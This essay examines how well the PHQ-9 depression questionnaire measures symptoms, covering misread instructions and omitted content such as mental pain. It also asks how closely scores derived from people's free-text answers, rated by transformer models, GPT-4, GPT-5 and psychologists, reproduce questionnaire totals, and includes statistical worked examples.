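In *Confused by the doctor's questionnaire* (Mittan, 2025), Zachary Cohen, who led the study, gives the example of people taking weight-loss drugs. They want a poor appetite, so it probably shouldn't count as a sign of depression. Suppose someone on such a drug also sleeps late every day of a two-week holiday, enjoys it, and has 5 points from other items. Their total is 5 if they count only symptoms that bother them, but 11, a positive screen, if they count how often each symptom occurs. Cohen suggests rewording the instructions to ask clearly about either bother or frequency, but the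 study didn't test a new wording.

The evidence that these differences distort total scores is weaker. In both samples, average PHQ-8 totals were similar whichever reading people had used. On a second depression questionnaire, clinical participants who had considered only frequency scored about a third of a standard deviation lower than those who had considered both. Correlations between individual PHQ-8 items and matching items on that questionnaire also differed by reading, but only 40 clinical participants had used the literal reading, too few to estimate the correlations precisely. The study also used an adapted PHQ-8, which, for instance, split "poor appetite or overeating" into two items, so the results may not apply exactly to the standard form.

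Clinicians may also interpret a score differently from the patients who produced it. Agrawal, McAuliffe and colleagues (2026) asked 1,408 patients at 14 clinics around Milwaukee how they had just scored their symptoms on the PHQ-9. Only 10.7% had scored by severity alone (how much they experienced the symptoms), while 28.6% had scored by frequency alone and 60.7% by a combination of the two. Of 87 mental health clinicians recruited through a national mailing list, 79.3% said they interpreted PHQ-9 scores as symptom severity.

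The mismatch is smaller than those figures suggest, because 71% of the patients had at least partly considered severity. The total score can also indicate how severe someone's depression is, even if each answer only counts days, because it adds up nine symptoms. The problem is greatest for people whose symptoms are intense but infrequent. A patient with two unbearable days a week will answer "several days" and score 1 on each symptom, which a clinician could mistake for mild symptoms. At the largest clinic, 7% of patients had gone by severity alone, compared with 28% at another, and the study couldn't identify the reasons for the difference.

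In *An intensive longitudinal study on interpretation issues with the PHQ instructions*, Seizer and Schiepek (2026) examined whether the frequency and burden of symptoms diverge in daily life. Every day, 23 depressed patients recorded their symptoms and how burdensome these were. Together they provided 1,290 days of records and completed 236 weekly PHQ-9s. Frequency and burden were highly correlated. Each predicted the weekly PHQ-9 score on its own, but neither had a distinct effect when both were in the model.

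The simplest explanation is that a bad week usually brings both more symptoms and more distress, so it makes little difference which one a patient reports. However, 23 patients are too few to rule out that some report mainly one or the other, and Seizer and Schiepek found uncertain signs of such differences. The ambiguity probably matters more for single items, and for people whose symptoms are frequent but don't trouble them, than for average totals.

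Two people can write the same sentence about sleeping late, yet one may score the PHQ-9 sleep item 0 and the other 3. Software trained to predict PHQ-9 scores cannot predict both answers from that sentence.

### What the nine items leave out

The PHQ-9's content validity depends on what it is supposed to cover. It includes every symptom on the DSM list but covers less of what people with depression describe when they can choose the topic.

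The largest study of this is PROCEED, an online survey of 1,912 people with depression, 464 informal caregivers and more than 600 clinicians in 52 countries. They answered open questions about depression and what they wanted from treatment, including one about the hardest aspect of depression to live with. The researchers sorted the answers into 80 topics, 64 about symptoms and 16 about daily functioning. About 17% of participants mentioned mental pain, which was one of the most common topics but isn't on the DSM's list of depression symptoms.

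Mental pain differs from low mood, although researchers disagree about how separate it is from depression. *High depression symptomatology and mental pain characterize suicidal psychiatric patients* describes it as a painful awareness that one's self has changed for the worse, often with shame, guilt or fear. The article also cites research showing that mental pain is greater in people who have attempted suicide than in those who have not.

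Other common depression measures have the same gap. *Heterogeneity of outcome measures in depression trials* (Veal, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 450 trials and identified the 25 measures used most often, including the PHQ-9. Clinicians and people with experience of depression then compared the content of these measures with the 80 PROCEED topics and found that none of the 25 covered mental pain.

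This criticism of the PHQ-9 is stronger when the form is used to follow treatment than when it is used to screen. If a patient's worst symptom is missing from the form, the score can fall while that symptom stays the same. Kan, Jörg and colleagues (2020) note in *Patients’ and clinicians’ perspectives on relevant treatment outcomes in depression* that symptom measures don't fully capture what patients and clinicians mean by remission. For screening, a missing topic matters only if asking about it would identify people whom the other items miss. Mental pain may accompany low mood so regularly that an extra item would find few new cases. The same could be true of anxiety, which Fried and Nesse list as common among depressed patients although it is not a DSM criterion.

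The PHQ-9 also doesn't record why someone has a symptom. Trouble sleeping nearly every day scores 3 whether the person is depressed, works nights or has a newborn. The form covers only the last two weeks, so someone who has been low for two weeks and someone who has been low for ten years can give identical answers. The answers don't show what a symptom means to the person, either. Two people may both feel like failures on more than half the days, one because his business has just closed and the other because of a belief she has held since childhood.

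A few written sentences can include all of this. But software that converts them into a number on the PHQ-9 scale discards most of it, so the extra detail helps a clinician only if they also read the text or a good summary of it.

### What people mention unprompted

*Freely Generated Word Responses Analyzed With Artificial Intelligence Predict Self-Reported Symptoms* (Kjell, Johnsson and Sikström, 2021) examined how much a very short open answer reveals about each DSM symptom. The researchers asked 411 people online whether they had been depressed over the last two weeks. Participants answered with five descriptive words, then completed the PHQ-9. The researchers turned each person's words into an embedding and used it to predict each PHQ-9 item separately.

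The predictions correlated best with the item on low mood (0.60), followed by loss of interest (0.54) and low energy (0.51). Correlations for sleep, appetite and concentration ranged from 0.44 to 0.47. The weakest were for thoughts of death or self-harm (0.38) and slowed or restless movement (0.30). Fewer people reported these last two symptoms, which left less variation to explain and may partly account for the lower correlations.

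These correlations partly reflect how pleasant or unpleasant people's words were, so they don't show that people named the symptoms. When the researchers estimated this pleasantness and controlled for it, the average correlation across the nine items fell from 0.47 to 0.22, and the one for sleep fell from 0.44 to 0.12. Someone who writes "sad, empty, alone" gets a high predicted score for poor sleep largely because unhappy people tend to sleep badly. Two of the three researchers had co-founded a company that works on diagnosing psychiatric disorders from language.

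*Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression* (Ganesan, Eijsbroek and colleagues, 2024) reports how often people mention each PHQ-9 symptom in free text. It uses 955 of the paragraphs that Gu and colleagues collected by asking people whether they had been depressed in the past two weeks. GPT-4 identified which symptoms each paragraph explicitly mentioned. The table compares these counts with the share of the same people who scored at least 1 on the matching PHQ-9 item.

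| Symptom | Mentioned in the paragraph | Reported on the PHQ-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low mood | 96% | 76% |
| Loss of interest | 54% | 76% |
| Tiredness | 25% | 85% |
| Low self-worth | 24% | 71% |
| Sleep problems | 11% | 75% |
| Poor concentration | 9% | 72% |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 6% | 40% |
| Appetite problems | 5% | 69% |
| Slowed or restless movement | 3% | 45% |

Nearly everyone mentioned mood because the question was about being depressed, and the count includes people who wrote that their mood was fine. Tiredness was the symptom people reported most often on the form, yet only a quarter of the paragraphs mentioned it. People had been told to write about whatever was most important and meaningful to them, so they had no reason to go through a list of symptoms.

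The counts are approximate because GPT-4 sometimes mislabelled a phrase. In one published example, it labelled "my emotions are unpredictable" as poor concentration. Such errors couldn't explain gaps as large as those for sleep and appetite.

### What silence can mean

If a man writes nothing about his appetite, he may be eating normally, he may be ashamed of overeating, or he may not realize that appetite has anything to do with depression. A scoring rule that treats unmentioned symptoms as absent scores all three cases the same.

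The problem is most serious for thoughts of death or self-harm. In the data from Ganesan and colleagues, 53 of the 955 people mentioned such thoughts in their paragraph, while 379 reported them on the PHQ-9 in the same session. So at least 326 people reported the thoughts on the form but left them out of their paragraph. That is at least 36% of the 902 people who didn't write about such thoughts, compared with 40% of the whole sample who reported them, so leaving them out of the paragraph was almost no evidence that a person didn't have them.

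The share who reported these thoughts was unusually high because about half the participants were recruited because they reported a diagnosis of depression or anxiety. More than half of the 379 people who reported them chose "several days", the mildest answer above zero.

Ganesan and colleagues told GPT-4 to estimate symptoms that a paragraph didn't mention from the rest of its text. For thoughts of death or self-harm, GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.75 with people's own answers when the paragraph mentioned the subject, but at only 0.21 when it didn't. The 0.75 figure is imprecise because it comes from 53 people, but the gap is very large.

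A more capable reader than GPT-4 would probably not do much better, because the paragraphs contained too little information about suicidal thoughts. Two psychologists scored 209 of the same paragraphs, and their ratings of the suicidal thoughts item correlated at 0.30 with people's own answers, about the same as GPT-4's (0.31). GPT-5 did slightly worse, at 0.25.

Other symptoms are easier to infer. GPT-4's scores for tiredness correlated with people's own answers at 0.58 when they mentioned being tired and 0.51 when they didn't, probably because tiredness tends to increase with the other symptoms. A total score based on someone's language can therefore be roughly right even if the software misses their suicidal thoughts.

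On the PHQ-9, everyone answers a question about every symptom, so nobody leaves one out because they didn't think of it. People can still hide symptoms, and someone who fears being sent to hospital can tick "not at all" for suicidal thoughts. That answer may be false, but the person has at least considered the question. When a free-text answer doesn't mention suicidal thoughts, a reader can't tell whether the writer considered the question.

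Asking an open question about each symptom would reduce the problem. In *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, Hur, Heffner and colleagues (2024) wrote nine open questions based on the PHQ-9 items, such as how people had been eating and whether this differed from usual. Comparing with usual helps because a DSM diagnosis requires a change from the person's normal state, which the PHQ-9 doesn't assess. However, the researchers replaced the item on death and self-harm with a question about what people found satisfying or dissatisfying in their lives, so suicidal thoughts would still come up only by chance.

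### Whether the tone of an answer predicts change

Hur and colleagues used those answers to test whether writing contains information that the current PHQ-9 score lacks. They ran two studies, in which 179 and 288 people completed the follow-up. Participants filled in the PHQ-9, answered the nine questions in about 20 to 25 words each, and repeated the PHQ-9 three weeks later. In the second study, they wrote their answers the day after the first PHQ-9. Other participants, and separately ChatGPT, rated how positive or negative each answer was.

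People who wrote more negatively tended to have higher PHQ-9 scores three weeks later, even after adjusting for their first score, age, gender and education. This held in both studies, whether ChatGPT or people rated the writing, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.96. A program that counted positive and negative words didn't predict change in either study, so the useful information was apparently in how people combined the words.

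The effect was small, particularly in the larger study. When the researchers predicted each person's change from a model fitted to everyone else, predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.43 in the first study and 0.17 in the second. The model therefore explained only about 3% of the variation in the second study, and part of that 3% came from the first PHQ-9 score, which was also in the model. Most participants had few symptoms, with average scores of about 6, so the findings may not apply to people with severe depression.

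The result also doesn't prove that people's writing contains early signs of change. One PHQ-9 score is an imperfect measure of how depressed someone is now, and a second measure taken at about the same time can correct some of its error. Suppose nobody's depression changed at all over the three weeks. The two PHQ-9 scores are noisy measures of the same level and correlate at 0.84, as in the second study, and negative tone correlates at 0.59 with each of them. In a regression that predicts the second score from the first score and tone, the standardised weight for tone is

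(0.59 − 0.59 × 0.84) / (1 − 0.59²) ≈ 0.14

Tone would appear to predict change when none had occurred. This may not matter much for a clinic, because a better estimate of someone's current state is also useful. Either way, the studies support using written answers alongside the PHQ-9, as Hur and colleagues recommend, but don't show that written answers could replace it.

### What respondents and clinicians think of each format

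People who have tried both written answers and rating scales see advantages in each. In *Precise language responses versus easy rating scales*, Sikström, Pålsson Höök and Kjell (2023) had 304 people describe their depression in free text, in single words and on a rating scale. About half reported a current diagnosis of depression or generalised anxiety disorder. All the respondents then rated each format from 0 to 4 on 12 statements. Forty nurses, psychologists and doctors read the questions without answering them and guessed how respondents would rate the formats. The table gives average ratings for five of the statements.

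| Statement | Respondents: free text | Respondents: rating scale | Clinicians' guess: free text | Clinicians' guess: rating scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 3.05 | 2.11 | 2.86 | 1.93 |
| Lets me elaborate | 3.27 | 0.98 | 3.21 | 1.05 |
| Easy | 2.21 | 3.07 | 1.56 | 2.95 |
| Fast | 1.81 | 3.06 | 1.00 | 2.77 |
| Would prefer to use | 2.52 | 2.44 | 1.44 | 2.84 |

Respondents found free text more precise and the rating scale easier and faster. Clinicians predicted this but overestimated the burden of writing. They also expected respondents to clearly prefer the rating scale, but respondents had no significant preference overall. Sikström and colleagues nevertheless conclude that respondents prefer free text, which is a stronger claim than their data support.

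Clinicians who assume patients won't want to write may therefore be wrong. But the respondents were paid volunteers on a research website, and the clinicians had not tried the formats themselves. Patients who are exhausted or struggling to concentrate might find writing harder. In this study, people with a diagnosis saw a bigger speed advantage in the rating scale than others did.

The precision ratings measure how well people felt they could express themselves, so they don't show that a score computed from the text is more accurate. Someone can feel that a paragraph describes their state exactly even though it leaves out half of their symptoms.

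### One person in both formats

Consider an invented woman, Ruth, whose main complaint is that she feels numb. On several days in the past two weeks she has also thought that she would be better off dead. This frightens her, and she tells no one because she is afraid of losing her job. When a clinic asks her to describe how she has been, she writes:

"I'm not sad, I'd almost prefer that. Everything seems to be happening behind glass. My son got his place at college in May and I had to remind myself to look pleased. It's been like that since. I sleep ten hours if I can. I get to work and nobody has noticed anything."

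The PHQ-9 has no item for numbness, so Ruth has to fit it into the items on mood and interest. The word "bothered" is especially hard for her because not much bothers her any more. The table shows how she might answer under each reading of the instructions.

| Item | How often it happened | How often it bothered her |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of interest | 3 | 1 |
| Low mood | 1 | 1 |
| Sleep | 3 | 0 |
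| Tiredness | 2 | 1 |
| Appetite | 0 | 0 |
| Low self-worth | 1 | 1 |
| Concentration | 2 | 1 |
| Movement | 0 | 0 |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 6 |

Ruth screens positive if she goes by frequency, but not if she follows the instructions literally. Either way, she reports her thoughts of death if she answers honestly. A clinician who reads her individual answers will see this and can ask about it, even if her total is only 6, but a clinician who sees only the total will miss it. The PHQ-8 has no question about thoughts of death.

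Her paragraph contains much that the form misses. It describes the numbness and shows that she can't enjoy good news, that this has lasted since May and that she is hiding it at work. A clinician would probably take it seriously, but software that relies mainly on tone could give her a low score because she writes so flatly and says that she isn't sad. A language model scoring each item would probably detect the loss of interest and the long sleep, but it would have no direct evidence of her thoughts of death. In the study by Ganesan and colleagues, GPT-4 scored that item 0 for 88% of people, although only 60% had given that answer themselves.

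The clinic could ask Ruth to write first and then give her the PHQ-9. Kjell and colleagues used that order so the items' wording wouldn't influence what people wrote. Ruth would still have to answer the question about death and self-harm, even if she hadn't mentioned either in her paragraph.

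## How closely written answers reproduce questionnaire scores

Most of the evidence on written answers comes from studies in which people write about their mood and then fill in the PHQ-9, and researchers test how well software predicts the score from the writing. With current methods, scores predicted from a single paragraph correlate with PHQ-9 totals at about 0.7, but are still off by several points for individual people.

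### From counting words to using context

Early programs counted words in fixed categories. In *Beyond words*, researchers applied one such program, LIWC, to texts by 62 college applicants. Three categories (drives, motion and numbers) accounted for 18% of the variation in PHQ-9 scores, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. This is probably an overestimate, because the researchers used the same 62 people to choose the three categories from a longer list.

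Bag-of-words methods represent each word by numbers that reflect its meaning, then combine the numbers without regard to word order, so "not happy, just tired" and "not tired, just happy" get the same score. Ignoring word order matters a lot for answers written in prose, though little for lists of separate words.

Kjell, Sikström and colleagues (2022), in *Natural language analyzed with AI-based transformers predict traditional subjective well-being measures*, tested how closely computer analysis of written answers could predict rating-scale scores. In the study, 608 Americans described, in ten words and again in a text, whether they were in harmony and whether they were satisfied with their lives, then completed a five-item rating scale on each subject. For the texts about harmony, predictions from a bag-of-words method had a correlation of 0.47 with scores on the matching scale. For BERT,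 an early transformer (a language model that takes context into account), the correlation was 0.74. When the researchers gave BERT one word at a time, without context, the correlation fell to 0.54, so context accounted for most of the gain. For lists of words, BERT improved the correlation only from 0.75 to 0.79.

Combining each person's four answers raised the correlation to 0.85 for harmony and 0.80 for satisfaction. These results are for well-being, which people may find easier to sum up in a few words than nine symptoms of depression.

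### Four ways of answering the same question

Gu and colleagues ran a similar test for depression. They asked, "Over the last 2 weeks, have you been depressed or not?" Participants answered in four formats:

- choosing five words from a list of 31
- writing five words
- writing five phrases of up to five words each
- writing at least a paragraph

Participants were told to write more, and in stronger terms, about being depressed if they had been depressed, or about not being depressed if they hadn't. These instructions make the answers easier to score than an ordinary reply to "How have you been?" Participants also answered parallel questions about worry, then completed the PHQ-9 and three other questionnaires.

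The researchers used RoBERTa-large, another transformer, to turn each answer into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. To keep the model from memorising its sample, they used ridge regression, which chooses the weights b to minimise

Σ(actual score − predicted score)² + λΣb²

The second term penalises large weights, and a higher λ penalises them more. To assess the models by tenfold cross-validation, the researchers fitted a model on nine tenths of the 963 people, predicted scores for the remaining tenth, and repeated this until everyone had a predicted score. For the final test of the registered models, they recruited 145 people 41 months after the first group and predicted that correlations would exceed 0.50.

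| Format | Correlation with PHQ-9, first 963 people | Correlation with PHQ-9, 145 new people | Two-week retest correlation | Median time, depression and worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen words | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 61 seconds |
| Written words | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 134 seconds |
| Written phrases | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 159 seconds |
| Written text | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 243 seconds |
| PHQ-9 (time includes an anxiety questionnaire) | – | – | 0.85 | 85 seconds |

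The models worked about as well on new people as they had in cross-validation, despite the gap of more than three years, which is good evidence that they were not just overfitted to their first sample. The new sample had only 145 people, so its differences between formats could be due to chance. In the larger sample, words chosen from a list gave significantly smaller errors than the other three formats. This format is also the most like a questionnaire, because the list consisted of the words that earlier participants had used most often to describe their depression.

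Combining chosen words with the written text raised the cross-validated correlation to 0.77. Using all eight answers, including the four about worry, raised it only to 0.78. Answering all eight questions took the new participants about eight minutes, compared with less than one minute for the PHQ-9.

### Whether the scores are stable

Two weeks later, 122 of the 145 people answered everything again. Their language-based scores were less stable than their PHQ-9 scores, with retest correlations of 0.66 to 0.74 compared with 0.85.

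The language-based scores probably vary more than the PHQ-9 scores mostly because of noise. Someone whose state has barely changed may mention sleep one week and work the next, or write less because they are in a hurry. Gu and colleagues suggest that the language-based scores may vary more because they pick up real changes that the questionnaire misses, but this is unlikely to be the main reason. If people's depression had changed a lot in two weeks, their PHQ-9 scores would not have stayed so similar, unless many people had answered from memory or habit.

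This is a problem for monitoring, where a clinician has to tell a real change from random variation. A service could reduce the noise by asking for more than one answer, but the score from all eight answers still had a retest correlation of only 0.76.

### Sick leave and healthcare visits

Gu and colleagues also asked participants about sick leave and healthcare visits due to mental health problems. The table shows how strongly these correlated with the PHQ-9 and with a score that software computed from what participants wrote about depression.

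| | PHQ-9 | Written text |
|---|---|---|
| Sick leave, last three months | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Sick leave, last year | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Healthcare visits, last year | 0.35 | 0.32 |

The written text did nearly as well as the questionnaire. Gu and colleagues go further, claiming that language-based scores matched or beat rating scales in 9 of 12 comparisons. But six of those nine compare text about depression with questionnaires about anxiety or worry, so they may show only that depression is more closely related to sick leave than worry is. Comparing each questionnaire with text on the same subject reduces the count to 5 of 12.

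These correlations are all imprecise. Most participants reported no sick leave or visits, so a few people had a large influence on the results. With a sample of 145, a correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value from about 0.14 to 0.44.

### Why more information is not more validity

Supporters of free text often point out that it contains more information than a rating scale. Gu and colleagues measured this with a diversity index based on Shannon entropy, which describes how unpredictable a set of answers is. If p(x) is the share of answers that are x, the entropy is

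H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and the index is 2 to the power of H. Four equally common answers give an index of 4, while a question that everyone answers identically gives an index of 1. In the first sample, the index was 561 for written phrases, 437 for written text, 389 for written words, 61 for the PHQ-9 and 24 for chosen words.

Chosen words had the lowest index but predicted PHQ-9 scores best, because entropy measures all variation, including variation unrelated to depression. If people were asked to name the street they grew up on, their answers would have a very high index but tell us almost nothing about their mood.

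Validity depends on the information that two measures share, which is −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits for normally distributed scores with a correlation of r. By that formula, the score from chosen words shared about 0.55 bits with the PHQ-9 total, and the score from written phrases shared about 0.47, even though the phrases were far more varied.

The index also depends on sample size, because larger groups use more distinct words. For written phrases, it fell from 561 in a sample of 963 people to 313 in a sample of 145, while for the PHQ-9 it stayed at about 60.

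Watson, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Rating-Scale Measures with Text-Derived Items*, used a more relevant test of information, which measured how much a text improves the estimate of a person's depression once the rating-scale answers are available. In their study, 693 upper-secondary students in China completed a rating scale, wrote an essay and finished 12 sentences. A language model scored each text for depression in four ways, and the researchers kept the scores that added most to the scale's precision.

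In the held-out test data, the texts added as much information as up to 6.3 extra rating-scale items. After ten items, 46.3% of students had a sufficiently precise estimate with the texts included, compared with 35.5% without them. The combined scores also agreed better with the students' own ratings of suicidal intent. But the researchers first reduced each rating from an 11-point scale to two categories, because many students mostly chose the endpoints. This discarded some of the scale's information and probably made the texts look more valuable.

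### The supposed upper limit

Noise in two measures limits how strongly they can correlate. Kjell and colleagues and Gu and colleagues both describe their correlations as approaching this theoretical upper limit, but neither study calculates it correctly.

Suppose that a language-based score X consists of a true value T plus an error, and a questionnaire score Y consists of a true value U plus another error. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values, they make both sets of scores more spread out but don't change how the two vary together:

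cov(X, Y) = cov(T, U)

The reliability of X is var(T) / var(X), the share of its variation that isn't error, and the same goes for Y. Dividing both sides of the equation by the standard deviations of X and Y gives

r(X, Y) = r(T, U) × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

This is the attenuation formula, which *A standard for test reliability in group research* credits to Spearman. The correlation is highest when the two measures have the same true values, so that r(T, U) is 1, and it then equals the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

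Gu and colleagues instead averaged two figures for each questionnaire: its retest correlation and the typical correlation between one item and the rest. For the CES-D, a 20-item depression questionnaire, this gave an upper limit of 0.78. But their language-based score correlated with the CES-D at 0.83, so 0.78 cannot be the limit. Part of the mistake is that the second figure describes single items, and a total score is much more reliable than any one item because errors in different items partly cancel out.

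Kjell and colleagues made a similar mistake by treating the harmony scale's average correlation between items as one measure of its reliability. That correlation was 0.76, and by the formula for Cronbach's alpha, the total of five such items has a reliability of 0.94.

The next table shows the limits that the attenuation formula gives for Gu and colleagues' new sample, with retest correlations as the reliabilities.

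| Format | Limit with PHQ-9 | Actual | Limit with CES-D | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen words | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Written words | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Written phrases | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Written text | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The actual correlations are close to these limits, but the limits are low because the language-based scores are noisy. A perfectly reliable language-based score could correlate with the PHQ-9 at up to √0.85, or 0.92, so there is still plenty of room for improvement. Much of that improvement would have to come from more repeatable scores.

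These limits are also only estimates. If some people's depression really changed during the two weeks, the retest correlations understate reliability and the limits should be higher. Corrections based on the attenuation formula can be unstable, too. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1. That simulation imitated laboratory tasks with much noisier scores than these questionnaires produce.

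### Answers given in one sitting

One correlation in the table, 0.79 for chosen words and the CES-D, is above its limit. Chance could explain such a small excess, but so could related errors in the two measures, which the limit assumes are unrelated. People answered all the questions in one sitting, so someone who had slept badly the night before might have written more gloomily and given higher ratings than usual. Someone who wanted to be taken seriously might have exaggerated in both.

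*Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* explains that unrelated errors always weaken a correlation, whereas related errors can strengthen it. If the errors correlate at c, the formula gains a second term:

r(X, Y) = r(T, U) × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y) + c × √((1 − reliability of X) × (1 − reliability of Y))

If two measures have the same true values and reliabilities of 0.80, their expected correlation is 0.80 when their errors are unrelated and 0.90 when their errors correlate at 0.5. The extra 0.10 comes from shared error and doesn't make either measure a better guide to depression.

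The order of the questions may have had a similar effect. Everyone wrote before completing the questionnaires, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the writing could have influenced the ratings. People who had just spent several minutes explaining how depressed they were may have chosen ratings to match. Collecting the writing and the ratings on different days would remove some of the shared error, but people's depression could also change in between.

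### What a correlation of 0.69 means in points

If predictions are correctly calibrated, their typical distance from people's actual scores is

standard deviation × √(1 − r²)

In Gu and colleagues' first sample, PHQ-9 totals had a standard deviation of 7.56, and predictions from the written text correlated with them at 0.69. The typical error is therefore 7.56 × √(1 − 0.69²), or about 5.5 points. The PHQ-9's severity bands are mostly five points wide, so a prediction is often wrong by a whole band.

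Predicting the average score for everyone would give a typical error of 7.56 points. Using one paragraph reduces that error by 28%, and using all eight answers reduces it by 37%, to 4.7 points.

If the errors are roughly normal, someone with a predicted score of 7 has about a one-in-three chance of scoring 10 or more on the actual PHQ-9, and someone with a predicted score of 13 has about a one-in-four chance of scoring below 10.

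Noise in the questionnaire explains only part of the typical error of 5.5 points. With a retest correlation of 0.85, the PHQ-9's standard error of measurement in this sample is about 2.9 points. The squares of independent errors add, so a perfectly reliable PHQ-9 would still leave a typical error of √(5.5² − 2.9²), or roughly 4.6 points.

The software would also tend to underestimate the most severe depression and overestimate the mildest, because uncertain regression predictions fall closer to the average, which was 11.6 in this sample. People with a PHQ-9 total of 24 would get a predicted score of about 17.5 on average, and people with a total of 2 would get about 7.

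The correlation would probably be lower in an ordinary clinic, because Gu and colleagues recruited about half of the first sample for having a diagnosis, and the sample's scores were unusually spread out. In the PHQ-9's original validation study, the standard deviation was about 5.8. If language-based scores had the same relationship to PHQ-9 totals in that study, with the same amount of noise, a correlation of 0.69 would fall to about 0.59.

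### Depression or general distress

Depression and anxiety often occur together, so even good measures of the two will correlate. In Gu and colleagues' first sample, the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety questionnaire, correlated at 0.82. When software predicted both totals from the same eight answers, the predictions correlated at 0.93.

The depression and anxiety predictions start from the same numbers, which most clearly reflect how distressed someone sounds. Distress predicts both totals, while the subtler features that separate depression from anxiety are mostly lost. Kjell and colleagues found the same effect for well-being. The harmony and satisfaction scales correlated at 0.85, but the scores predicted for them correlated at 0.96.

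Asking separate questions appears to solve the problem. When the depression score came only from an answer about depression and the anxiety score only from an answer about worry, the two scores correlated at 0.55 to 0.64, depending on the format. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend asking about each condition separately.

But these single-answer scores were noisy, and noise also lowers correlations. For written text, the depression and anxiety scores correlated at 0.56 and had retest correlations of 0.66 and 0.53, respectively. Dividing 0.56 by √(0.66 × 0.53) gives an estimated noise-free correlation of 0.95. The same calculation for the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 gives 0.96. Across the four formats, the corrected correlation ranges from 0.83 to 0.99, so separate questions may distinguish depression from anxiety little better than the questionnaires do.

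Models that predict the difference between someone's standardised PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores provide better evidence that writing can separate depression and anxiety. With all eight answers, the predicted and actual differences correlated at 0.38. That is modest, but the difference between scores on two closely related questionnaires is itself noisy. A service that needs to tell depression from anxiety could train software to predict that difference, because a depression score alone might be high for someone who is mainly anxious.

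### Predicting symptoms without training

Gu and colleagues trained their models on people's questionnaire totals. Ganesan and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-5 score 955 of the same paragraphs without any such training. Both models first scored the symptoms the writer had mentioned, then used those scores to estimate the rest. Newer models have since replaced both.

The first two columns of figures below are average item scores, calculated from the published distributions for all 955 people. The other columns are correlations with the PHQ-9 answers given by the 209 people whose paragraphs two psychologists also rated.

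| Symptom | Average, self-report | Average, GPT-4 | GPT-4 correlation | GPT-5 correlation | Psychologists' correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low mood | 1.43 | 1.32 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Loss of interest | 1.38 | 1.02 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Tiredness | 1.76 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Sleep problems | 1.56 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Low self-worth | 1.38 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
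| Poor concentration | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Appetite problems | 1.37 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Slowed or restless movement | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Total | 11.6 | 6.6 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

GPT-4 ranked people about as well as Gu and colleagues' trained model, but its totals were 5 points too low on average. It underrated every symptom, especially appetite, tiredness and sleep. About 35% of people gave their tiredness the maximum score of 3 ("nearly every day"), whereas GPT-4 gave that score to 0.4% of them. One likely reason is that people seldom write how many days a symptom occurred, so a rater has no clear grounds for choosing "nearly every day". A clinic that applied the usual cut-off of 10 to GPT-4's totals would miss many people who score above it on the questionnaire.

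Adding 5 points to every total would correct the average for this sample, but not the errors in individual symptoms. The right adjustment might also differ for other people or instructions. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) found that the choice of model and instructions can strongly affect scores for interviews.

GPT-4's scores also misrepresented how symptoms occur together. Its scores for slowed or restless movement were too closely related to its scores for other symptoms, as if it generally attributed this symptom to depressed people. It gave 47% of people a score above zero for movement, close to the 45% who reported the symptom, but these were often different people. Its scores for thoughts of death or self-harm were too weakly related to its scores for other symptoms.

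A published example shows how GPT-4 filled in gaps. The writer felt overwhelmed by domestic and financial responsibilities and resentful about the lack of help. GPT-4 scored appetite as 1 because "stress often affects eating habits". It inferred four other symptoms in a similar way. Together with appetite, these supplied 5 of the 9 points in its total. GPT-4 then called the total "moderate", although 9 is in the mild band.

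GPT-5 did not improve on GPT-4. It found explicit mentions of thoughts of death or self-harm in 13% of the paragraphs, compared with 6% for GPT-4. For the remaining paragraphs, its scores for those thoughts were almost unrelated to people's own answers (correlation 0.05).

In the last row, the total scores from two language models, two psychologists and Gu and colleagues' regression all correlated with the questionnaire at 0.68 to 0.70. The psychologists also agreed more closely with each other (0.83) than with the people who had written the paragraphs. The main obstacle therefore seems to be the limited information in a single paragraph, so improving the questions may help more than improving the models. Gu and colleagues also found little benefit from more training data after 500 to 700 people, and their early attempts to fine-tune models on more than 15,000 answers brought no significant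 gain.

### Whether software inherits the questionnaire's faults

A model trained on PHQ-9 totals learns which words go with a high total, so it can also learn to reproduce the questionnaire's errors in measuring depression.

Random errors in questionnaire scores mostly average out over hundreds of people, but systematic errors don't. If people with a chronic illness score 4 points too high because the illness disturbs their sleep, energy and appetite, a model trained on PHQ-9 scores will learn to add points when someone mentions hospital appointments. It will also learn from the scores of people who misread the questionnaire's instructions. Mentions of mental pain, which the PHQ-9 omits, will affect the model's predictions only as far as they help to predict scores on the nine items it includes.

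Judged against the PHQ-9, a model that correctly ignored the hospital appointments would appear less accurate.

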